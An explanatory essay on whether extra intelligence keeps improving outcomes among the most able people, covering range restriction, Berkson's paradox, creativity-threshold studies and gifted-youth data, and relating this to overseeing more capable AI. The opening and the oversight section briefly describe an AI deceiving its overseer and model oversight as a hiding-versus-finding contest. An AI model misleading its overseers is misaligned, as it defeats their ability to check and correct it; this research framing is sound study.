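# Does Greater Intelligence Keep Paying Off at the Top, and What That Means for Overseeing AI

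## What is being asked: returns to ability, and the gap between overseer and AI

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is the capacity to reason, learn and solve problems, and people who have more of it do better on average at school and at work. Researchers disagree about whether very able people keep gaining from still more ability, or whether past some level the extra ability hardly shows in their results. People also already supervise AI systems that outperform them on some tasks, often with help from weaker AI models, and they need to know how much a supervisor can still catch when the AI is far more capable.

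The second question depends on the first. If extra ability at some task stops improving results just above the level of the best people, an AI system could be far more able than its supervisor in every area and still produce work barely better than the supervisor's own. The supervisor could then judge that work roughly as one professional judges another's. If results keep improving instead, the system's work moves further and further beyond anything the supervisor could have produced. The link is loose, because some work is much easier to check than to do, and a system with nothing left to gain on the task itself might still get better at misleading whoever checks it.

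Economics writer Noah Smith described the first dispute, over returns to ability, on his blog Noahpinion in 2026. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, yet productivity growth was only decent and most people's days looked the same as before. Institutions and other frictions may be slowing AI's effects, or intelligence itself may have diminishing returns. Smith quotes AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually makes little visible difference. By contrast, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least when many AI systems work together.

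### General ability and how tests measure it

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely to be good at completing number series or rotating shapes in the mind. Psychologists call what these scores have in common general ability, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any single test, with the rest due to narrower skills and measurement error. No test measures *g* perfectly, though some track it more closely than others. Researchers who lack IQ scores often use the SAT, the American college admissions exam, as a stand-in. Frey (2019), in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, reports correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 between the SAT and measures of intelligence, depending on the sample and how researchers define intelligence.

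An IQ test first produces a raw score, such as the number of correct answers. The test's makers compare this with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age and convert it to a scale on which the average is 100 and scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points on this scale. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. About 1 person in 44 is two SDs or more above average (IQ 130), 1 in 740 is three or more (IQ 145), and 1 in 32,000 is four or more (IQ 160). A country with ten million adults would have about 228,000 people with an IQ of at least 130, but only about 320 with an IQ of at least 160.

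These figures describe the ideal curve. Real tests are less reliable far from the average, where test makers have few people to compare with. *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (Haier, 2014) notes that the margin of error is often larger for high scores, and also warns against reading IQ points like inches or grams. A person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2 percent but is not 30 percent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, because scores only have meaning relative to other people's. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, similarly claimed that his scale did not measure intelligence and only placed people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities, according to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012).

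### Four shapes that returns can take

Returns to ability are how much an outcome, such as income or patents, improves for a given increase in ability. If a graph of the outcome against ability is a straight line, each step in ability adds the same amount. On a flattening curve, each step still adds something, but less than the step before, and on a steepening curve each step adds more. The curve may also rise to a threshold and then reach a plateau, where more ability brings no further improvement. The threshold hypothesis is the claim that human achievement has such a plateau, with the threshold often put at IQ 120.

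Writers often fail to distinguish a flattening curve from a plateau. While the curve is still flattening, the most able candidate remains the best choice by a small margin, but once it reaches a plateau, extra ability adds nothing and an employer might as well choose among the candidates on other grounds.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) relates skill at a game to general ability using a curve with a plateau at each end. Below a minimum level of general ability, a player has no skill at the game, as when a toddler plays chess. Above that minimum, skill rises in a straight line until a second point, where it stops rising, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues tested this on a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" cannot lose,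 because any move by the opponent leaves the count between one and four short of 21. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers, and a player who knows them all cannot improve further. Language models of different general strength wrote programs to play the game. The programs' skill was flat among the weakest models, climbed through the middle and went flat again once models had found the winning strategy. The researchers measured general strength with a ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, which they admit is imperfect, and the points at the low end strayed from the predicted line.

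The counting game has a task ceiling, a best result that no mind can improve on. Many real tasks have no visible ceiling, and how much greater intelligence helps with them depends on what else is in short supply. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with an idea from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. The period matters because a shortage that can't be fixed within a year can ease over twenty. Particle physicists today lack the data to choose between their theories, and greater intelligence would not help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

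Ability is also distinct from speed and number of copies. Amodei describes powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs in millions of copies. Such a system could change a great deal even if greater ability no longer brought further benefits, because it would do so much more thinking. Smith makes much the same argument. Evidence that AI has large effects is therefore weak evidence about returns to ability.

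### Why the shape depends on the scale

Test scores have no natural unit, so "flattening" and "steepening" are ambiguous. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, imagine a test of three skills that people acquire in order: reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 seem natural, but 0, 6, 9 and 10 would be just as defensible, because the first skill is arguably a much bigger step than the second, and the second a bigger step than the third. We can add an invented outcome to this example, the number of boxes of old papers that each person can sort in a day at an archive.

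| Skills mastered | Boxes per day | Score in equal steps | Extra boxes per point | Score in unequal steps | Extra boxes per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| English | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| English, written Latin | 10 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1.3 |
| English, written and spoken Latin | 12 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The returns to skill fall from 6 boxes per point to 2 when the steps are equal but rise from 1 to 2 when they are unequal, even though the people, their order and their work are the same in both cases.

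Real scores leave similar room for different spacings. Bond and Lang spaced American schoolchildren's reading scores in different ways without changing the children's order. Depending on the spacing, the growth in the gap between black and white pupils from kindergarten to third grade ranged from zero to 0.6 SD.

Specialists do not fully agree on how serious the problem is for IQ. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary but every point is the same size. Yet Haier also says that a gain of three points means something different at 100 than at 133, which would not be true on an interval scale. Bond and Lang treat test scores as ordinal, meaning that they only rank people, and *A Misuse of IQ Scores* likewise puts IQ scores on an ordinal scale "at best". Some researchers make an exception for Rasch scales, on which each extra point multiplies the odds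 of answering a question correctly by the same factor, but that is only one way to define equal steps. The ordinal reading fits better with how test makers produce IQ scores. They convert raw results to fit a bell curve, so a step of one SD reflects a change in how rare a score is. Using percentiles instead doesn't solve the problem, because the range from two to four SDs above average covers only about two percentile points, and almost any outcome that rises within it will seem to rise steeply.

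*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that measures of AI have the same problem. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The choice of scale also affects how large a gain in outcomes looks. A system that goes from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability gains less than one percentage point, but its average run between failures grows from 100 tasks to 1,000.

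A claim about curvature therefore needs a named outcome and a stated scale for both axes. Bond and Lang suggest spacing scores so that they best predict a later outcome of interest. In a study of returns to ability, however, spacing the scores so that every point brings the same extra income makes income rise in a straight line by construction, and only some other outcome can show a curve.

Whether there is a plateau doesn't depend on how ability is scaled. If everyone above a certain score does equally well, stretching the ability scale won't make the line rise, nor will it flatten a line that does rise. This makes the threshold hypothesis easier to test than a general claim of diminishing returns.

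### Who gains, and from whom

Some payoffs are absolute, such as whether a bridge stands, which doesn't depend on how good other engineers are. Other payoffs are positional, which means they depend on being better than rivals. The winner of an election or a patent race may be only slightly better than the runner-up and still take everything, so rewards can rise more steeply at the top even where extra ability improves the work less and less. Income mixes both kinds of payoff, which makes it hard to interpret.

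What a person gains from their ability can also differ from what society gains. A trader who interprets the news a second before everyone else makes money largely at other traders' expense. A scientist who invents a vaccine may earn a salary and a prize while millions of people benefit. Amodei guesses, from experience in the field rather than a data set, that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries are usually new tools or techniques, and that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. If that is right, the most able biologists' earnings are a poor measure of how much their ability benefits society.

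### Above the human range

Evidence from people stops at the most able people, and it is scarce well below that level. A researcher who wants a few hundred subjects at least four standard deviations (SDs) above average has to search a population of ten million, and studying only such people weakens any correlation with ability (range restriction). On a bell curve, only about eight of the world's eight billion people would be at least six SDs above average. The scale has no meaning beyond the most able person, because there is nobody left to rank against. Chollet mocks the idea of a future AI with "10,000 IQ", and measurement experts would surely agree with him on this point.

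The systems some researchers have in mind are far outside this range. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for an AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They borrow a theoretical score to put such a system on the same scale as people. The score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simple tasks given more weight. They use it as an aid to thought and do not try to score anyone with it.

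Any statement about AI far above the human level is thus an extrapolation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Returns to ability might climb steadily through the human range and then hit a ceiling just beyond it. They might also flatten among people and then rise again, for instance if, as Smith speculates, nature contains regularities too diffuse for a human mind to grasp and an AI could exploit them. Extrapolation is also difficult because the idea of general ability describes how people's scores on different tasks correlate, and AI systems have much more uneven profiles. A system can be far better than people at proofs and worse than them at something most adults find easy.

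### Overseers and the capability gap

An overseer is the person or AI model that judges, corrects or approves another system's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as deliberately monitoring what a system does and intervening when needed. Intervening requires the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to act. In one of the paper's examples, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The capability gap is how far the supervised system exceeds its overseer in ability relevant to the task. In the radiology example it is small or absent, because the radiologist can also read the scans. The gap was wider with the Jacobian conjecture, where Terence Tao, by Smith's account the greatest living mathematician, turned to AI for help in understanding the solution. *Measuring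 AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses a separate term, oversight gap, for the shortfall between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Even a highly qualified overseer leaves an oversight gap if they have no time to check the work.

People often supervise others who are more skilled than they are. For example, a restaurant owner who cannot cook may employ a gifted chef. The owner can taste the food, compare expenses with revenue and notice whether diners come back. But the owner cannot judge most of what happens in the kitchen, and may not find out about careless handling of shellfish until a customer falls ill.

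Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) say such supervision should stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. They use medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but much of what it has absorbed is outdated or debunked. They ask whether people with no medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or a medical book. These people can't judge the advice directly, as the restaurant owner can judge a dish by tasting it.

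When an AI is actively trying to get something past its overseer, the benefit of greater ability is relative, because the AI only has to be better at hiding than the overseer is at finding. Engels and colleagues model oversight as such a contest. Each side's skill rises with its general ability along its own curve, so the size of the gap in general ability does not by itself determine who wins. Raising both sides' general ability by the same amount helps the side whose skill improves faster with ability.

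## Why evidence from the top of a distribution misleads

A study of only top scientists, chess players or executives would usually find a weak correlation between intelligence and performance even if every extra point of IQ brought the same gain at every level, and some such studies would find a negative one. Researchers who use these studies to test whether extra ability stops mattering often find a weak correlation or none. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) quotes several popular authors who take such results at face value, including Malcolm Gladwell, who accepts a threshold at an IQ of around 120, and Anders Ericsson and Robert Pool, who write that IQ and productivity do not correlate among scientists.

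### Range restriction

The correlation between ability and an outcome depends on the slope, which is how much the outcome rises with each step in ability, and on how much the people in the study differ in ability. When a study includes only very able people, they differ little in ability, so the correlation shrinks even if the slope stays the same.

Suppose that ability and some outcome have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, and that we measure both in population standard deviations (SDs). Each extra SD of ability then adds half an SD to the outcome on average, and all other factors, such as effort and luck, add variation with an SD of 0.87. Among the top 1 percent on ability, people with an IQ of about 135 or more, ability has an SD of only about 0.31. Differences in ability within this group therefore produce variation in the outcome with an SD of about 0.16, while the other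 factors still produce 0.87. The correlation drops to about 0.18, and ability accounts for 3 percent of the variation in the outcome instead of 25 percent, even though an extra SD of ability still adds half an SD to the outcome.

In general, if *r* is the correlation in the population and *u* is the group's SD of ability divided by the population's, then

correlation in the group = *u r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² *r*²)

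With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.31 this gives 0.18. Researchers usually have the opposite problem, because they know the correlation *c* inside a select group and want the one in the population. The standard correction is the same formula turned round:

correlation in the population = (*c* / *u*) / √(1 − *c*² + *c*² / *u*²)

The correction assumes that the line is straight and that people scatter around it equally at every level of ability. Because it assumes there is no plateau, it can't be used to test for one. To do that, researchers have to estimate the slope directly among the most able people, which takes a large sample. With 100 people from the top 1 percent in the example above, the 95 percent margin of error around the true slope of 0.5 would run from about zero, which would look like a plateau, to about one, which is twice the true slope.

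Most discussions of range restriction concern people missing from the bottom, since a sample of experts leaves out everyone who never became one. Kell and Wai worry more about people missing from the top, and use "right-tail range restriction" for studies with too few people who score very high on the trait, too few of the very best performers, or both. One study of chess and intelligence recruited 90 players with Elo ratings from 1,311 to 2,387. Grandmasters start at about 2,500, and the world's top ten averaged 2,789 in 2019, so the study included nobody in the range that separates the best players from the merely excellent.

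A short time window can have the same effect. A study of American football players measured their performance over four seasons, roughly the length of an average career, but the top ten players in one all-time ranking played for 15 years on average. A four-season window would have missed most of what made them exceptional.

### Test ceilings

A test can only separate two people if it contains questions that one of them gets wrong. More than 2,000 students in the American high-school class of 2018 had a perfect SAT score, and their scores don't show which of them was most able. Kell and Wai imagine a study in which 57 percent of people worth at least $30 million had perfect scores, against 59 percent of billionaires. The billionaires might still be considerably more able, because everyone above the test's ceiling gets the same score, but a reader would conclude that ability makes almost no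 difference at that level of wealth.

A test that is only slightly too easy can be more misleading, because it can produce a false plateau. If the most able students know how to answer every question, the difference between a perfect score and a nearly perfect one mostly reflects careless mistakes. Students with either score will then do about equally well later in life, and a graph of success against scores will flatten near the top even if success rises steadily with ability. One remedy is to use a test meant for older people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children into middle age, gave the SAT to 12- and 13-year-olds.

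Measures of success have ceilings too, as Kell and Wai show with figures from the same study. Among participants who had scored in the top 1 percent as children, 24 percent earned a doctorate, compared with 44 percent of those in the top 0.01 percent. Counting master's degrees and doctorates together makes the two groups look almost the same, at 61 and 63 percent, because it treats a one-year master's degree and a doctorate as the same achievement.

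### Diverging tails

The tallest basketball players are not the best ones, and the people with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best players of their time. This pattern appears almost everywhere that two things correlate. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, considers whether too much of a useful trait can hurt performance, for instance because very tall players are less agile. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but it would be odd if every case had its own hidden one.

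Lewis's more general explanation is that success depends on several things at once. He imagines a world where wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are uncorrelated. Each extra point of intelligence adds the same amount of wealth, however intelligent someone already is. Suppose ten people are at +4 SD in intelligence and around 500 are at +3 SD, and each person's wealth is the sum of their two scores. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, so the smarter group is richer on average, by 4 points to 3. But the most conscientious of ten people will typically be about 1.5 SDs above average, while the most conscientious of 500 will be about 3 SDs above. The richest person in the larger group will therefore have about 6 points, compared with about 5.5 for the richest person in the smarter group.

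Lewis also explains this geometrically. If we plot many people's success against their ability, the points roughly fill a tilted ellipse. The most able person is the point furthest to the right, which is different from the highest point, the most successful person. A weaker correlation makes the ellipse rounder and moves these two points further apart.

A second picture, which shows the size of the effect, represents ability and success as two arrows. The cosine of the angle between them equals the correlation. At 60 degrees the correlation is 0.5, and four steps along the ability arrow take a person only two steps in the direction of success. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-squared, the share of variation explained, but the calculation only works if it is the correlation.) In general, if the correlation is *r*, people at +4 SD in ability, who are 1 in 32,000, average 4*r* SD in success. With a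 correlation of 0.5, their average success is +2 SD, a level that about 1 person in 44 reaches.

In a country of ten million adults, the person with the highest IQ would be a little more than 5 SDs above average. If IQ and success had a correlation of 0.5, we would expect that person to be about 2.6 SDs above average in success, and the chance that they were also the country's most successful person would be well under 1 percent. Likewise, the most successful person would have an expected IQ of about 140, and tens of thousands of less successful people would have higher IQs. In this example, higher IQ predicts greater success at every level, but an observer looking at the most successful person might well conclude that IQ stops mattering at about 140.

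Ability is still a useful guide despite the divergence. Someone choosing between two strangers for a basketball team, knowing only their heights, should pick the 6'11" one over the 6'4" one.

### Choosing people for their success

Range restriction and diverging tails can make a real relationship look weak. Selection can also make a positive relationship look negative. Allen Downey's *Berkson Goes to College* describes an imaginary elite university whose students average 700 on both the verbal and the maths test. The two scores have a correlation of about 0.7 among all test-takers but a negative correlation among the university's students, so a student with a 750 in verbal probably scored below the university's average in maths. This can happen when a university admits people on their combined scores, because a student who is weaker in one subject gets in only by being stronger in the other.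 Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias, a name that comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from the two scores collide at admission.

Similarly, height helps enormously in getting into professional basketball, but Kell and Wai report that among professionals its correlation with performance is trivial and sometimes negative. A short player has to be exceptional in other ways to get in.

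This problem is at the centre of a dispute about a review in the journal *Science*. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 data sets on 34,839 top performers in sport, science, chess, music and other fields. They found that the best adults and the best young people were mostly different individuals, and that among the very best adults, those who reached the highest peaks had performed worse when young. Nobel laureates had less impressive early citation records than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 Elo points above those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points behind them at age 14. World-class performers had also practised a wider range of activities and specialised less.

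The geneticist Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias* on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, objects that early and adult performance are positively related in the population. He calls the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". The computer scientist Alex Dimakis also sees Berkson's paradox in the review, and says it also neglects base rates. Ordinary young athletes so outnumber outstanding ones that most adult champions will come from the ordinary group, even if each outstanding youngster has a far better chance of becoming one.

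Güllich and colleagues acknowledge the point about base rates and give the numbers. Fewer than 1 percent of young athletes reach international junior championships, but those who do make up 28 percent of the athletes who later compete internationally as adults. Their odds of competing at that level are 49 times those of other young athletes. Early performance can therefore be an excellent predictor even though early and late stars are mostly different people.

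The review reports that the top 1 percent in childhood cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-thirties are "99% different people". This means that, of everyone in at least one of the two groups, 99 percent are in only one. Since the second group is five times as large as the first, the figure would be 80 percent even if every top-scoring child became a top earner. It would be about 94 percent if ability and earnings had a correlation of 0.5, and about 99 percent if they were unrelated. The reported figure does point to a weak relationship, but it combines one data set that followed bright children forward with another that traced high earners back, and a mismatch between the two could easily distort it.

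Whether Berkson's paradox explains the negative relationship depends on how people got into the samples. Suppose early and adult performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 in the population. The correlation inside a sample then depends on the rule for choosing it:

| Who is in the sample | Correlation between early and adult performance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 1 percent in early performance | 0.18 |
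| Top 1 percent in adult performance | 0.18 |
| Top 1 percent in the two added together | −0.55 |

Choosing people purely for their adult performance weakens the correlation but does not reverse it. The correlation reverses only if early performance also influences who ends up in the sample, though a small influence is enough. In this example, it falls just below zero if early performance counts a tenth as much as adult performance. Sport probably meets this condition, because clubs and federations invest in strong juniors and drop weak ones. A boy who was unremarkable at 14 is unlikely to still be competing at 25 unless he improved unusually fast.

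The critics' explanation fits the chess result less well, since Güllich and colleagues chose those players by their adult rankings. But that result compares just 15 players with nine others. If ratings at age 14 had a standard deviation of 150 points, a gap of 62 points or more would occur by chance about one time in three.

In their review, Güllich and colleagues consider whether range restriction or regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) could explain their results. They reject both because neither would produce a negative relationship. They are right about these two, but their argument does not rule out selection on early and adult performance together. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, uses simulations and long-term records from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse the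 relationship between predictors and success. The size of this effect depends on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite.

Macnamara's CV (2026) lists two further letters to *Science* by the review's team, "Associations and populations" and "Target population, sampling, and relevant conclusions". The titles suggest that the letters defend the review by specifying which population its findings describe. If so, the defence is reasonable. The negative relationship may correctly describe people who are already at the top, and a talent scout choosing among them could use it. But a parent or coach can't infer from it that a child would go further by doing worse at first. Nor can anyone infer from a flat or negative relationship between IQ and success among eminent people that a higher IQ would not have helped them.

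### Ability among the successful, and success among the able

Researchers can ask how able people are, on average, at a given level of success. Or they can ask how successful people are, on average, at a given level of ability. Only the second question is about returns to ability. (Even then, something else that able people tend to have, such as well-off parents, may be responsible for part of the gain.)

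The two questions can have very different answers. Imagine a country where people of average ability earn $60,000 a year and each extra SD of ability adds $20,000. One person in a thousand, chosen at random, also wins a lottery that pays $1 million a year. People who earn $80,000 are 1 SD above average in ability, and people who earn $120,000 are 3 SDs above. But people who earn more than $500,000 are all lottery winners, and as a group their ability is average. A graph of average ability at each income would therefore rise and then drop back to the population average, but a graph of average income at each ability would be a straight line, because the lottery adds an average of $1,000 at every level. Real luck is less extreme, but the top of any income distribution will contain many people who got there through unusual circumstances.

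Studies that start with successful people can also overstate the returns to ability. To show that ability still matters among experts, Kell and Wai use attendance at Harvard as a rough sign of very high ability, because its admissions are demanding. Twelve percent of US senators had studied there, compared with 6.6 percent of members of the less prestigious House of Representatives. The share was 12.2 percent among billionaires and 9 percent among people worth at least $30 million. The pattern was the same for other elite universities. But a Harvard education also brings contacts and prestige, which could help a career whatever the student's ability.

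Even if ability were measured perfectly, a larger share of top scorers in a more elite group would not show that extra ability helps at the top. Suppose that ability makes no difference to a political career above an IQ of 120, and that all senators but only half of representatives are above that level. About 11 percent of people with IQs over 120 are in the top 1 percent of the population, so we would expect about 11 percent of senators and 5.5 percent of representatives to be in the top 1 percent. The senators' share is twice as high, much as in the real data, even though this example assumes that the threshold hypothesis is true.

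Data on successful people can still show whether greater intelligence keeps helping at the top if we also know how many people there are at each level of ability. Suppose that of 100 winners of some prize, 20 have IQs between 130 and 145 and five have IQs above 145. The lower range has more winners, but it also has about 16 times as many people in the population. Someone with an IQ above 145 was therefore about four times as likely to win as someone in the lower range.

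A simpler method is to select people by ability, using a test hard enough to tell them apart, and then follow them long enough to see what they achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth did this, whereas a well-known Swedish study of earnings measured average ability at each wage level.

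## Achievement among the most able people

If the threshold hypothesis is true, people with an IQ of 150 achieve no more on average than people with an IQ of 125. Most tests of this idea concern creativity, because it began as a remark about creativity tests. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford studied divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question, such as what else a shoe could be used for. He wrote that a high IQ was almost necessary, but not sufficient, for a high score on tests of divergent thinking. Later researchers mistook this for a claim about a threshold, according to Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*.

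If ability is necessary but not sufficient for creativity, a graph of creativity against ability fills a triangle. People with low ability are all uncreative, while people with high ability range from uncreative to very creative. Average creativity still rises across the whole range of ability, because the upper edge of the triangle keeps rising. If there were a threshold, the average would stop rising at some point. Guilford later looked for such a break himself. Most of his graphs were roughly triangular, but none had a break, and he concluded there was no threshold.

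The hypothesis also drew support from Lewis Terman's study, which followed gifted American children for decades. Wai and Brown (2021) note in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* that some writers took the study as a sign that high ability does not guarantee eminence. That is true, but eminence is so rare that most gifted children would not achieve it even if every extra IQ point improved their chances. Terman himself came to believe that great achievement in almost any field takes a lot of general ability.

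### Creativity tests

The best evidence for a threshold comes from a study of 297 adults by Emanuel Jauk and colleagues, who used a computer to search for the IQ at which the relationship between intelligence and creativity changes. They found a threshold at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas people produced, 100 for producing a couple of original ideas, and 120 for producing many. But they found no threshold for creative achievement, meaning what people reported having made or done. A typical sample of this size would include only about 27 people with an IQ above 120.

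Other results are inconsistent. Of nine earlier studies that Weiss and colleagues list, five found a threshold, at IQs anywhere from 85 to 120, and four did not, among them the two that deliberately included many gifted pupils. *An analysis of convergent and divergent thinking* (Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant break among 854 children, 238 of whom had an IQ above 130. Weiss and colleagues used three statistical methods to reanalyse two data sets of about 450 people each, and found no threshold. Their data don't justify their recommendation to abandon the idea altogether. Each data set had fewer than 50 people above an IQ of 120, so the margin of error around a correlation in that group would be about plus or minus 0.3, while the correlations in the full samples were only 0.19 and 0.27.

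*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested 9,358 pupils in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, whose average IQ was about 120. It found that the link between IQ and the number of ideas pupils produced weakened above an IQ of about 102, rather than 120. Up to that point, each extra 15 IQ points went with about 1.6 more ideas on a test of unusual uses for everyday objects. Above it, 15 points went with only 0.4 more, so the number of ideas did not plateau. The evidence for any change in slope was modest, since the model with one bend scored only slightly better than a straight line on the researchers' own criterion. The test also counted ideas without rating their quality.

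Guilford's original claim has held up better. *Is creativity without intelligence possible?* (Karwowski, Dul and colleagues, 2016) found the "necessary but not sufficient" pattern in eight studies with 12,255 participants. *Intelligence in childhood and creative achievements in middle-age* (Karwowski, Kaufman and colleagues, 2017) reports a Warsaw study that compared intelligence at age 11 with creative achievement at 52. High achievement was unlikely for people who had scored low as children, and this pattern was stronger in science, invention and writing than in dance or cooking.

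However, an ordinary weak correlation can produce much the same picture. Suppose ability and creativity correlate at 0.25 and neither is necessary for the other. In a study of 300 people, we would expect fewer than one to have both an IQ below 85 and creativity at least two SDs above average, so that corner of the graph would usually be empty. In any case, the claim is about people of low ability and doesn't address what happens at the top.

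### Large samples of ordinary people

Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, tested the idea that beyond some point an applicant is "good enough". They used four data sets with 170,286 people in total. One paired American soldiers' test scores with ratings of their job performance, and the other three paired students' test scores with their later college grades. According to *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011), a NeoAcademic blog post about the research, they drew a smooth curve through each data set, tested for bends, repeated the test for people more than one standard deviation above average, and compared the slopes in four bands of ability.

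Performance rose with ability throughout the range in all four data sets, and the relationship was often stronger at the top than at the bottom. This is good evidence against a plateau at an IQ of around 115 or 120. The curve did not flatten near the top even for college grades, which have a ceiling that should flatten it. But the top band was broad, containing everyone more than one SD above average, or about one person in six in a typical population. Grades and job ratings also measure competence at set tasks, which may depend on ability differently than original work does.

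*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) looked at a wider range of outcomes, including education, work, health and social life. It used four studies that followed representative groups of Americans and Britons, 48,558 people in all. Ability in youth explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation, depending on the outcome. Allowing the relationship between ability and outcome to be curved instead of straight raised the share explained by only 0.1 percentage points on average. The researchers found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping and almost no sign that they did harm.

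Mental health may be an exception. Czerwiński (2025) cites studies in which higher intelligence is associated with better mental health over most of the range but with worse mental health at high scores. One of these studies examined bipolar disorder in over a million Swedish men.

The figure of 0.001 sounds decisive, but it says little about the very top. Suppose that each SD of ability adds half an SD to some outcome, which is about the strongest relationship that Brown and colleagues found, and that the line then goes completely flat at some IQ. Allowing for the bend would add the following to the share of variation explained:

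| Where the line goes flat | Added share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 0.03 |
| IQ 120 | 0.006 |
| IQ 130 | 0.001 |

Accounting for a complete plateau above an IQ of 130 would improve the overall fit by no more than the average that Brown and colleagues dismissed as practically insignificant, because so few people score that high. A representative sample of 48,558 people would include about 1,100 with an IQ above 130 and about 65 above 145.

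### Precocious children followed into middle age

Researchers in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth looked for such people by inviting children who had scored in the top few percent on school tests to take the SAT before they turned 13. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) report that the children's scores were spread out much like those of students finishing high school.

*Intellectual Precocity*, by Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who run the study, describes what happened to more than 2,300 participants from the top 1 percent. The researchers divided them into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13 and compared the groups more than 25 years later. On an ideal bell curve, the bottom quarter would have IQs of about 135 to 137, and the top quarter would start at about 142. People in the top quarter were considerably more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate,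 published research or literary work, or obtained a patent. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2 percent have a doctorate and about 1 percent have a patent. Results were similar when the researchers took account of people's degrees and the quality of their universities, so better credentials do not explain the whole difference.

Two groups of children had scored even higher, in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in maths or verbal reasoning. One was from the original study and the other from a talent search at Duke University. Vanderbilt University, which houses the original study, says the Duke figures cover what people had achieved by age 40.

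| Achievement | Duke group (259 people) | Original study (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten programme | 16% | 23% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4% | 8% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |

The two groups differ a lot, which is a reason not to read much into any single percentage. But both did far better than the general population, and the researchers report that they also did better than the top 1 percent as a whole.

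The share of people with a doctorate keeps rising with ability at the top, but whether the rise steepens or flattens depends on the scale. Fewer than 2 percent of all adults have a doctorate, compared with 24 percent of the study's top 1 percent and 44 percent of its top 1 in 10,000. On the bell curve, the average IQs of these groups would be about 100, 140 and 160. The share with a doctorate therefore rises by about 11 percentage points per 20 IQ points between 100 and 140, and by 20 percentage points between 140 and 160, so the curve appears to steepen. It appears to flatten when measured in odds, because 20 IQ points multiply the odds of having a doctorate by about four in the lower range and by 2.5 in the upper one.

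People with the same total score can also have different strengths. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 for maths had verbal scores barely in the top 1 percent, and these profiles helped predict their careers. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field. Among 563 participants who had also taken spatial tests, SAT scores explained 10.5 percent of the differences in the kind of creative work they had produced by age 48, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 percent.

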